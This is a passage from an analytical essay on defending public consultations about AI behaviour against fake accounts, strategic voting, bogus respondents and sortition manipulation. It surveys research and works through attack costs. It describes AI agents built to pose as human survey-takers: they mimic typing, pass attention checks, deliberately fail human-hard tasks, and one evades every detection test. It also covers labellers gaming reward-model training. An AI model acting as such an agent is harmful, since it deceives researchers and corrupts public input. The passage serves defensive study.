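Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, seek a weaker guarantee. They assume that fakes make up at most a known share σ of the voters, and their rules favour the status quo. The rules aim for *safety*, meaning that fakes can't force a change that the honest voters don't want, and *liveness*, meaning that honest voters can still make a change if enough of them agree. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) notes that giving the status quo this special role avoids earlier impossibility results. Conitzer's theorem, for example, covers only rules that treat all options alike.

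For a single proposal, the worst case for safety is that every fake supports it. If half of the honest voters do too, its share of the vote is

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = ½ + σ/2.

If 10% of votes come from fake accounts, a proposal that gets more than 55% of the vote must have the support of a majority of honest voters. But if the fake accounts all oppose the proposal, honest voters, who cast 90% of the votes, have to supply the whole 55%. This requires support from 61.1% of them (0.55/0.90).

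| Assumed share of fakes | Share of all votes to exceed | Share of honest votes to exceed if all fakes oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% |
| One third | 66.7% | 100%, so no change can pass |

In the worked example, the 55% threshold raises the number of fake accounts needed to adopt the liberty statement from 21 to 34, well above the assumed 10% of the pool. But it lowers the number needed to block the common-good statement from 20 to 10, because 60 votes out of 110 are only 54.5%. Ten fake accounts, which the rule was supposed to tolerate, can therefore defeat an honest majority of 60%. The camp of 40 gains little from the threshold itself, since it would need 45% of the votes to block a change without fake accounts.

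The rule also needs a status quo, which would be the developer's own text if the developer already has a constitution or a Model Spec. The rule then protects the developer's choices against the public as well as against fake accounts. A minority that dislikes the current text would find it harder to change.

Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating σ, the share of fake accounts among voters, by checking a random sample. If the convener assumes 10% and the true share is 20%, a change can pass with the support of only 44% of honest voters. σ also doesn't include real people who vote as a bloc.

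For numerical questions, Shahaf and colleagues adapt the median rule. If the median is above the current value, the convener removes the highest fraction σ of the votes and takes the median of the rest. The value rises to this new median if that is still above the current value, and otherwise stays the same. With 100 votes and σ at 10%, the new median is about the 45th lowest vote instead of about the 50th.

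All this assumes that every honest person votes. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) allow for abstention and give the status quo a number of virtual votes. If a share μ of the whole pool abstains, a rule can offer both guarantees only if 3σ + 2μ is below 1. With 10% fakes, abstention must stay below 35%.

Participants in the Anthropic experiment skipped most statements, so a typical statement would be far outside this limit. The condition loosens to 3σ + μ < 1 if the people who vote are a random sample of the honest participants. In other words, fakes must cast less than a third of the votes on a statement. Randomly assigning statements and limiting votes per person would bring a consultation closer to this case.

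### Lying to a reward model

People who choose between responses in reinforcement learning from human feedback (labellers) can also misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are vulnerable to this. One of its examples has two labellers and two responses. Suppose, for illustration, that the first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about caution. Response A scores ½ on both, while response B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on caution.

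With honest answers, A wins because its total value is 1 and B's is ¾. If the first labeller pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A appears to be worth 0 to them, so its total falls to ½ and B wins. The first labeller gains ¼, and the second drops from ½ to 0. In the worst case, one strategic labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

Strict protection against manipulation can also greatly reduce the average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k labellers, any fully strategyproof method can end up with no more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or 0.1% with 1,000 labellers.

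They therefore propose a learner that is only approximately strategyproof. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate from each labeller's choices how much weight that person gives to each feature of a response.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Take the median across labellers for each feature, using every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

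A labeller who exaggerates can't pull the median far, for the same reason as in the chatbot example. Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates contain errors. This incentive is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is smaller when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours well. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeller halves this limit.

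The guarantee needs two strong assumptions. People's preferences must be weighted sums of known features, and the model must be able to combine any level of one feature with any level of the others. The second assumption fails in the example with A and B, where more detail comes with less caution. It would also fail for brevity and completeness.

The loss in accuracy has two parts. The first, roughly √(d/k), arises because the median differs from the average. It shrinks as more people take part, provided the median settles near the average, which needn't happen in a polarised group. If 60 people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 give it −1, the average is 0.2 but the median is 1, so the 40 lose their influence on that feature.

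The second part comes from estimation errors and grows roughly as k√(d/n). The rankings in OpenAI's 2025 survey give at most 120 pairwise comparisons for each of about 1,000 people. With 15 features, and leaving out constants and coverage, this part would be about 350, too large for the bound to give any useful guarantee. The learner may do much better in practice than its worst-case bound. But it does not protect against duplicates, since adding 21 fake labellers who agreed with the 40 would give that group control of the median.

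### What strategyproof training looks like

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask how a developer could combine preferences that people have already reported, assuming that those preferences are weighted sums of known features. They show that a method is strategyproof exactly when other people's reports determine each person's menu of model behaviours, and the developer deploys a behaviour that is everyone's favourite from their own menu. This result doesn't show how to build such methods, and listing them explicitly has been an open problem for decades, even in simpler settings.

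Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a large family of rules that people cannot game by misreporting their preferences. For each pair of responses, the developer counts which one each person prefers, ignoring how strongly, and chooses between them by any rule under which extra support for a response never hurts it. This extends the two-option exception to every pair of responses. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out because their model restricts people's preferences, so that the benefit from one answer adds to the benefit from the next.

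Drawing a random voter belongs to this family. The developer doesn't have to hold a lottery, because one model that randomises some of its answers can give each person the same expected benefit as the lottery would, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Kim and colleagues' method likewise turned shares of people into shares of answers.

Standard training comes close to this family, but people can still manipulate it if they choose their preferred response only most of the time. They gain by choosing it more consistently, which makes their preference look stronger. If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, they cannot exaggerate their preferences this way, so the method is strategyproof as long as the training questions resemble those the model will face in use. This doesn't contradict the example with A and B, where the liar invents a dislike and the developer adds up the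 strength of each preference.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices to compare the random-voter method with the model that maximises total benefit, to see how much benefit is lost by giving voters no reason to lie. They measured benefit relative to a model that picks between two responses at random.

| Choices about | Benefit lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
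| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss was larger where people disagreed more, which is also where they have the most reason to vote strategically. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, while the food data came from only 19. In theory, the loss can approach the whole benefit. The worst case is a small group that cares intensely about something when nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. A random draw will usually pick someone from the majority, and the small group suffers far more than the majority gains.

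The guarantee holds for any weights the developer gives participants, as long as the developer sets the weights before seeing the answers. It doesn't stop one person from using several accounts to gain their combined weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights has considerable power, and that standard training already sets them implicitly through who gets into the pool of labellers.

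## Can the panel of participants itself be faked?

Every attack described so far requires accounts or people inside the process. The convener's recruitment method determines how hard it is to get them in.

### Open links, paid panels and lotteries

Anyone with an open link can vote, so a campaign can send it to all its members. On Polis, one attacker can also vote many times by clearing browser cookies.

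An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys for money. Anthropic recruited through PureSpectrum, which controlled who got in, so nobody could flood the process by sharing a link. But a convener who buys a sample has to trust the supplier's data about its members. Huang and colleagues explain, for example, that Anthropic could not set a quota for race because it depended on PureSpectrum's demographic data. The convener also relies on the supplier to make sure that 1,000 accounts belong to 1,000 people.

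Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a policy question and make recommendations, usually recruit by lottery. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes two stages of recruitment. The organisers first invite a large random sample of the population, so an outsider can't create an invitation. The organisers then draw a panel from the volunteers so that it meets quotas for traits such as age and education.

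| Recruitment | Flood of outsiders | Fake or duplicate accounts | False claims about oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open link | Easy | Easy | Matter if the rule uses stated groups |
| Opt-in panel | Hard | Depend on the supplier's checks | Help to get into sought-after groups |
| Lottery | Hard | Hard | Can raise the chance of selection |

### People who say yes to everything

Someone who takes surveys for money earns the most by finishing many of them quickly. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, uses the term *bogus respondents* for people who make no effort to answer truthfully. In 2020 it found that these respondents made up 4–7% of opt-in samples, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*.

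Bogus respondents bias survey results as well as adding noise, because many of them say yes to whatever they are asked. In a 2023 Pew study, 8% of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least ten of sixteen questions, many of which were about rare experiences, compared with 1–2% of respondents in panels recruited by random sampling.

Bogus respondents also tend to claim that they are young or Hispanic. Pew Research Center found that errors for these two groups were nearly twice as large as for the general population. Pew suggests that bogus respondents choose these identities because researchers want more people from both groups. In December 2023, an opt-in poll made international news when it suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, as Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts. Pew put the real figure at about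 3%, according to UnHerd.

If a convener requires majority support among Hispanic participants, some of the deciding votes may come from people who falsely claim to be Hispanic.

Screening questions can increase the share of participants who say yes to everything. Suppose 8% of applicants do this, including on Anthropic's questions about familiarity with generative AI, and 58% of the rest, the share of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT in early 2023, pass honestly. The yes-sayers would then make up 13% of those admitted. If they were spread evenly over two opinion groups, a statement would need the support of about 83% of honest participants to reach Anthropic's cut-off, instead of 85%. Anthropic's data cleaning may have caught many of the yes-sayers.

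### Three ways to remove them

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways of cleaning a sample, using a Pew survey of 11,114 US adults from November 2024. The first used trap questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station, to which 10% said yes. The second was a commercial screening service that tests people before the survey starts. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a record in a national voter file.

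| Method | Respondents removed | Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, all adults | Ages 18–29 | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 2% or less | 2% or less |
| Screening service | 48% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 25% | 18% |

The identity check performed worst. Half of the respondents refused to give their contact details, and most of those who refused were genuine. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter but may have belonged to someone else.

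Trap questions worked well against respondents who say yes regardless of the question, but an attacker who reads the questions can avoid the traps. Cleaning the data can also make a headline figure less accurate. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for Donald Trump, the winner of the 2024 election, which partly offset the sample's tilt towards the Democrats. All three cleaning methods therefore slightly increased the error in the vote estimate.

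### An AI agent that takes surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. One part of the program reads each page and enters the answers, which a language model generates. The model starts with a randomly drawn age, sex, race, education, income, state and party, and keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them.

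The agent also imitates a person at a keyboard. It pauses for a plausible reading time, moves the mouse and types one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections. Westwood used OpenAI's o4-mini with a single prompt of about 500 words.

In 6,000 trials of 20 standard attention checks, the agent made ten errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed an impossible experience, so trap questions like Pew's would probably not have caught it. It also declined 97.7% of test tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in an old programming language.

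A short instruction was enough to bias its answers. Without one, it named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of trials, compared with 11.7% when it was told never to answer in a way that was negative towards China. In another test, it favoured one party's candidate almost every time while still reporting its assigned party membership, so a convener who checked the balance of parties in such a sample would not detect the bias.

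Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many fake answers would have changed which candidate led. The number ranged from 10 to 52, or roughly 0.6% to 3% of the sample. Moving the new result outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake answers.

These numbers are small because the polls were almost tied, but most statements in the Anthropic experiment were not that close. The median gap was 75 points, and fakes would need to fill 43% of the places on a panel to overturn a statement with that gap by simple majority. Westwood's figures apply better to statements close to a cut-off.

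An attacker doesn't need an advanced model either. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a test survey with text and image pages. Running on a single machine, the models made 600 attempts in about three hours and passed the attention checks on both pages every time. The page's code labelled each question and its possible answers, which made the task easier, so Panda and colleagues propose disguising those labels.

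### Passing a survey and surviving in a panel

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a panel. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch follow each account over time, check its device and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Westwood's agent never faced these checks. The objection is good, although one of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code, which makes the results harder to check but the agent harder to misuse.

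Several 2026 studies have since looked for AI on real panels. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that research funded by Prolific found text that a person probably hadn't written in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies. At a thirteenth company, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the share was about 16%. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from older scripts rather than modern chatbots. Westwood pointed out that Prolific profits from such a finding and that outsiders could not test its detection tool.

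Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried twelve detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that best distinguished the agents from the people. Their methods included checking typing rhythm and hiding instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

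| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Failing a test doesn't prove that an AI agent answered, because someone who pastes in text can fail too. The samples were also small, at 76 to 205 people per platform, and Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. Still, a convener's choice of supplier matters a lot.

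Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer, who knew every test and could practise on them, built an agent that was never caught, though it did not attempt the test for automated browsing. It took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while participants received $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to earn money from surveys.

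That reasoning applies to people who want the fee. A company that wants to change a line in an AI's constitution would willingly lose $5.23 per survey, and running a hundred such agents would cost it $623. Getting the accounts onto the panel would be harder than paying for them.

A vote on Polis is also harder to test than an ordinary survey. Typing rhythm was the most effective of the five tests, but most Polis participants only click agree, disagree or pass. A convener who wanted to use that test would have to make everyone type something.

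### Honest people who ask a chatbot

A real participant may also let a chatbot answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found signs of this in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, but saw no AI agents operating the browser. Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste reduced chatbot use but did not necessarily improve the data.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured ChatGPT use directly, using the chat histories and survey records that 408 Prolific workers shared. Most of them (68%) had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Since 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, a supplier that tracked people across studies could remove much of the problem. Suppliers have had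 little reason to do this, because researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions visibly banned AI and a payment decision was on record.

In more than half of the assisted submissions, people used ChatGPT to answer personal questions, such as those about their attitudes and preferences. In a consultation on AI behaviour, people who did this would pass on an AI system's view of how AI systems should behave. Ten such people in a panel of 1,000 might vote alike without having agreed to.

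### Lying to win a place in an assembly

A lottery is safe from most of these problems, but the second stage depends on what volunteers say about themselves. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy. 80% of the population is more concerned about climate change and 20% is less concerned, so the panel reserves eight places for the first group and two for the second. Of the 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned.

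A concerned volunteer who answers honestly has an 8 in 96 chance of being selected, or about 8%. If that person claims to be less concerned, they become one of five people competing for two places, and their chance rises to 40%. Nobody can check the claim because it is about an opinion.

The lie takes places from the minority that the quota was meant to protect. If six concerned volunteers told it, the four honest members would have to compete with them for the two places and would win only 0.8 of a place between them on average.

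No selection method can eliminate this incentive, because members of groups that rarely volunteer need a higher chance of selection to fill their quotas. But methods differ in how much a liar can gain. *Leximin*, which assemblies use widely, raises the lowest selection chances as far as possible. Suppose half of the panel must be old and half must be rural, and the pool has many young city dwellers, a few old city dwellers, a few young rural people and no old rural people. Each young city dweller on the panel would need an old rural person to balance the quotas, so young city dwellers have no chance. If one of them claims to be old and rural, another can join the panel, but only if the liar is on it too. Leximin therefore always selects the liar, because this gives the other young city dwellers the highest possible chance.

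| Method | What it does | What lying can gain | Treatment of honest volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Raises the lowest chances | Up to a certain place | Protects those with the lowest chances |
| Nash welfare | Maximises the geometric mean of the chances | Up to a certain place | Avoids very low chances |
| Minimax | Lowers the highest chances | Shrinks in proportion to the size of the pool | Can leave people with no chance |
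| Goldilocks | Limits both extremes | Shrinks as the pool grows | Nearly as fair as Leximin on real data |

Flanigan and colleagues tested the first three on data from eight real assemblies. Leximin and Nash welfare remained easy to manipulate even when the pool was much larger, and a volunteer could do so just by claiming the least common value of each trait. Minimax was much harder to manipulate, but in all eight cases it left at least one volunteer with no chance of selection.

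Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, designed Goldilocks to avoid both faults. It chooses selection chances that minimise

highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance,

where a larger γ gives more weight to people with low chances. If c volunteers lie together in a pool of n, and the pool contains enough people of each type, none of them can gain more than roughly √c/n, ignoring constants. De Azevedo and Gölz take another route and make every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. They prove that this also limits the gain from lying about as well as any method can in large pools.

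Organisers can reduce the incentive without changing the method. Flanigan and colleagues find that doubling the usual number of volunteers would help substantially, and so would dropping quotas on traits that strongly affect who volunteers. But dropping a quota on opinions may leave too few places for people with the minority view.

The organisers could also choose a panel they like. To prevent this, some publish an anonymised list of possible panels, usually 1,000, and draw one in public. Volunteers can then work out their chances of selection by counting the panels they are on.

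### How many fakes in a panel of 1,000?

The earlier examples added fake accounts to a pool of honest people. On a panel with 1,000 places, each fake account replaces an honest person. The table shows the results for those examples on such a panel, with the honest members still split 60 to 40 and supporting each statement at the same rates.

| Rule | Attacker's aim | Fakes among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
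| GAC, about 139 votes per statement | Block a statement with 95% and 90% support | 9 (0.9%) |
| Proportional slate with 75 places | Guarantee one place | 14 (1.4%) |
| Quadratic voting on ten statements | Adopt the liberty statement | 60 (6.0%) |
| GAC, everyone votes on everything | Block a statement with 95% and 90% support | 69 (6.9%) |
| PAV with ten places | Guarantee one place | 91 (9.1%) |
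| Note intercept, no penalties | Adopt a statement with 95% and 30% support | 164 (16.4%) |
| Simple majority | Adopt the liberty statement | 167 (16.7%) |
| Note intercept, no penalties | Block a statement with 95% and 90% support | 219 (21.9%) |
| GAC, everyone votes on everything | Adopt a statement with 95% and 30% support | 436 (43.6%) |

The GAC and note intercept figures assume that all the fakes are in the smaller camp. The quadratic figure assumes that honest people spread their credits evenly.

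Pew's trap questions flagged 18% of respondents, a larger share than most of these attacks need. Ordinary bogus respondents don't aim at a particular statement, so this doesn't mean that most opt-in panels have already lost control of their results. But they do make an attack harder to notice. If 60 people out of 1,000 failed the detection tests on Prolific, that would be a normal rate, and the attack on quadratic voting needs the same number. The nine accounts in the first row are fewer than the 24 genuine people in a thousand whom the tests would flag by mistake.

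The size of the supplier's pool offers some protection. Prolific had about 102,000 active US workers when Sehgal and colleagues ran their survey. If a convener drew 1,000 people from that pool at random, an attacker would need about 930 accounts to expect nine in the sample, and more than 20,000 to expect 167. The protection is much weaker if places go to whoever responds first, since software can watch for the study. It is also much weaker if the attacker's accounts claim traits that the convener needs more of in the sample.

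A lottery makes it difficult to get even nine fakes onto the panel, but it doesn't produce a random sample of opinion, because people choose whether to accept. A campaign can therefore be overrepresented even if all its members are real people who answer every question about themselves truthfully. Suppose 1% of the population belongs to a campaign about AI. All of its members accept an invitation, while only 10% of other people do. Campaign members then make up 9.2% of the volunteers. If the quotas don't happen to limit them, they would hold about 92 seats on a panel of 1,000, enough to guarantee themselves one of ten places under PAV.

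## What protects a process when the rule alone cannot?

Choosing participants by lottery keeps most fake accounts out, but it requires a list of the population and takes time. Many conveners instead share an open link and have to decide how much to ask of people before letting them vote.

### Easy access and weak identity

By default, Polis asks participants for very little identification. The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity* explains that a participant who returns on another device counts as a new person, and that someone can vote anonymously any number of times by using private browser windows. The makers accept this because the opinion map needs many votes on each statement, and a login screen would reduce the number. In Gelauff's data, about 8.5% of participants came back for a second session, but others may have returned under a new cookie.

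Conveners can slow down anyone who wants many accounts by requiring a Facebook or Twitter login. A convener with a membership list can email each person a single-use link, which excludes outsiders and keeps voters anonymous. The Computational Democracy Project notes that in a version with personal links, the convener has to merge all records that came from the same link. These measures help little when anyone may take part, because there is no membership list. Agora Citizen Network argues that this weakness stops Polis from growing beyond trusted communities.

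Stricter checks also turn away honest people, as Pew found when it tested matching respondents to a voter file. Suppose a check drives away half of each camp in the worked example. Liberty then trails by 30 to 20, and 11 fake accounts are enough to put it ahead, instead of 21. So the check is worth having only if it cuts the attacker's accounts by about half or more.

The losses may also be uneven, perhaps because the smaller camp distrusts whoever runs the check. If 15 of the 60 leave but 28 of the 40 do, the smaller camp falls from four places to two on a ten-place slate under PAV, even without an attacker.

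### Phone numbers and documents

In a phone check, the platform texts a code to a number and the user types it in. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of a number at about $3 a month, but an attacker who needs only the code can buy one for less. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes vendors who run thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan.

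On a panel of 1,000 split 60 to 40, an attacker needs 167 fake accounts to pass the liberty statement by simple majority. Phone verification for those accounts would cost about $43 at the US price and $823 at the Japanese price, though some purchased codes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's worked over 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which many platforms recognise and block.

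A convener could raise the price of fake accounts by refusing virtual numbers and accepting only phone numbers from countries where SIM cards are expensive. That would shut out honest people who live in other countries or have no phone of their own.

Checking identity documents makes fake accounts harder to create, but Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that AI can produce images of fake documents and lifelike faces for video checks. About 850 million people have no official identification. Document checks also reveal each participant's identity to the convener, which may discourage people from expressing unpopular views.

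### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials as a way to count people without identifying them. The system works in three steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks a passport or meets the person, and gives them one credential.
2. The person keeps the credential on a phone. To join a consultation, they send a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that they hold a valid credential and reveals nothing else about them.
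3. The consultation knows them by a pseudonym that works only there. A second sign-up with the same credential fails, and nobody can link the pseudonym to the person's activity on other services.

The first step is meant to stop AI systems, which cannot appear in person. Cryptography protects the other two steps. Adler and colleagues mention public input on the design of AI systems as a possible use.

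They prefer to have several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so that no single body controls who can take part. But one person could then hold several credentials. If a convener accepted five issuers, five people could supply the 21 accounts that liberty needs, and the convener could not tell which accounts belonged to the same person. Accepting only one issuer would prevent this but exclude anyone whom that issuer cannot or will not serve. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create extra ones for itself.

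People can also sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then let bots use the account. In a one-off consultation, a seller who had no plans to vote gives up nothing. Even at $50 each, 21 credentials would cost an attacker only $1,050. Credentials, like any identity check, also don't stop real people from voting as a bloc.

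British Columbia already issues a similar credential. The largest private system, World, had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. By October 2026 people in more than 150 countries could download its app, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that users must still visit an Orb, the company's iris scanner, to prove they are human. A consultation that required this proof would exclude anyone who lives far from an Orb or objects to the scan.

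Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World also offers checks for AI agents. Such a check can show that an agent is linked to a real person, but not that the person chose its votes. OpenAI would face a conflict of interest if it required World's credential, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that developed World. *Personhood credentials* had three co-authors at OpenAI when it was published in 2024, although the paper endorses no particular system.

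### Inviting people and assigning statements at random

Selecting participants by lottery makes it expensive to get fake accounts into a process. In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted invitations to about 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people for an online assembly on AI and information integrity. If each of Taiwan's roughly 23 million people had one number, an attacker holding 1,000 numbers could have expected about nine invitations and even fewer seats.

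A lottery excludes nearly everyone, but it can still measure public opinion. The Computational Democracy Project's *Millions of Participants* says that a random sample of 2,000 to 10,000 people is enough even for a very large population. However, people who were not invited may have ideas that the sample lacks. Austria's 2022 climate assembly ran alongside five Polis conversations, in which more than 5,000 people contributed input for its members. Barry's *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies* describes six ways to combine the two methods. If the public proposes statements and only the invited panel votes, fake accounts can flood the agenda but cannot decide the result. A campaign could still gain influence if its members accept invitations more often than other people do, and attackers could still pressure or bribe the few people with a vote.

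Conveners can also assign statements at random. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* calls Polis's own method "semi-random", because it favours statements that help to separate the groups. In the Anthropic experiment, giving each participant a fixed, random set of 38 of the 275 statements would have raised the number of accounts needed to block a typical statement from nine to about 65. An attacker who wanted a 90% chance of success would have needed roughly 90.

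Random assignment works only alongside an identity check. With cookies alone, an attacker can open new browser windows until they get the statement they want to vote on. Random assignment also doesn't reduce a bloc's share of the votes, and it can hurt small minorities. If 20 of 1,000 participants are blind, only about three of them will vote on any given statement about screen readers. X limits this loss by keeping its volunteer raters and adding a random sample of others.

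### Weighting people by how steadily they vote

A convener who cannot keep fakes out might give less influence to voters who may be fake. Community Notes has done something similar since September 2022, using a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that this pushed dissenters towards the majority. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint spectrum fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 users who were active both before and after the change, the correlation between their actual ratings and those predicted from their viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other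 raters.

The evidence is only suggestive, because X loosened its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. But long-standing users shifted more than newcomers, which fits the explanation that the new score changed their behaviour.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting people by how predictable they are, not by how often they agree with the outcome. The method first fits the usual Community Notes model. It then computes each rating's residual, the difference between the actual rating and the one the model predicts from the rater's viewpoint. It averages the squares of each person's residuals to get σ², then refits the model with that person's ratings weighted by 1/σ².

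This weighting protects a consistent dissenter. If a liberty supporter always rejects what the camp of 60 likes, the model learns that person's position and predicts the rejections, so their residuals are small and their weight is high. On X's data, the method reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 5.7%.

It is less kind to dissenters whose views don't fit on one line. Someone who sides with the 40 on liberty and with the 60 on everything else looks erratic, however sincere they are. A script that votes as the model expects looks very reliable. The table uses invented but plausible residuals for people who each cast 38 votes:

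| Participant | Typical residual | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member of a camp | 0.30 | 11 |
| Honest dissenter who fits neither camp | 0.45 | 5 |
| Script that follows the model | 0.15 | 44 |
| The same script after one vote that is off by 0.8 | 0.20 | 26 |

Even after its one dishonest vote, the script counts for more than twice as much as an ordinary participant and about five times as much as the dissenter. A convener could shrink this advantage by capping the weights. The proof that the method gives the most precise scores assumes that everyone rates honestly, and Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open how the method would change people's incentives. The method therefore spares some honest dissenters but offers little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

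### Looking for coordination after the vote

Once voting closes, a convener can look for ballots that are too similar. Suppose two honest members of the smaller camp give the same answer to a statement 80% of the time, independently for each statement. The probability that they match on all 20 statements is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. The camp's 40 members form 780 pairs, so about nine pairs would match by chance. With 40 statements, the expected number of matching pairs falls to 0.1, so a match becomes suspicious.

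Real opinions are not independent, so honest voters will match more often than this. Assigning statements at random weakens the test further. Two people who each vote on a random 38 of 275 statements share only about five, and a third of such pairs would agree on all five. A convener who uses random assignment to stop targeted attacks therefore loses much of the evidence of coordination.

The timing of votes can also help detect scripts. Polis exports include a time for every vote, and Gelauff found a strong daily rhythm: about 8% of votes came in the busiest hour of the day and 1% in the hour twelve hours later. A script that runs around the clock would cast about 4% of its votes in every hour. People also take about 10% longer over a statement when they disagree with the majority. These patterns can expose careless scripts, but an attacker who has read about them can copy them. Bursts of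 votes are weaker evidence, because a legitimate newsletter can also send many people to vote at once.

The convener can then rerun the result without the suspect accounts. But if the convener picks suspects by how they voted on the statement in question, honest voters can be removed too. After the attack by eight fake accounts, 12 of the 48 members of the smaller group oppose the widely supported statement. Removing all 12 raises its score from 0.713 to 0.95, but four of them are honest voters. A convener can avoid this by choosing the tests before seeing the result, basing them on votes on other statements, and publishing the list both with and without the suspects. Giving similar voters less weight, as Gitcoin did with its donors, is less drastic than removal, but it also reduces the influence of honest voters who agree with each other.

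### What open data gives away

Outsiders can run these tests only if they can see the votes. Journalists found the five accounts in the UK election because X publishes its ratings. Gelauff could study 119 Polis conversations because conveners had published their data, and found the error in how Polis chose statements because the code was public too.

The same records help an attacker. X's ratings reveal each user's position on the line of viewpoints. Polis exports list each participant's votes and opinion group, so an attacker can learn how to imitate a member of the smaller group.

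In a one-off consultation, a convener can avoid most of this risk by publishing results only after voting closes. Attackers can then use what they learn only in the next round. Live totals are riskier because they show how many more votes a statement needs.

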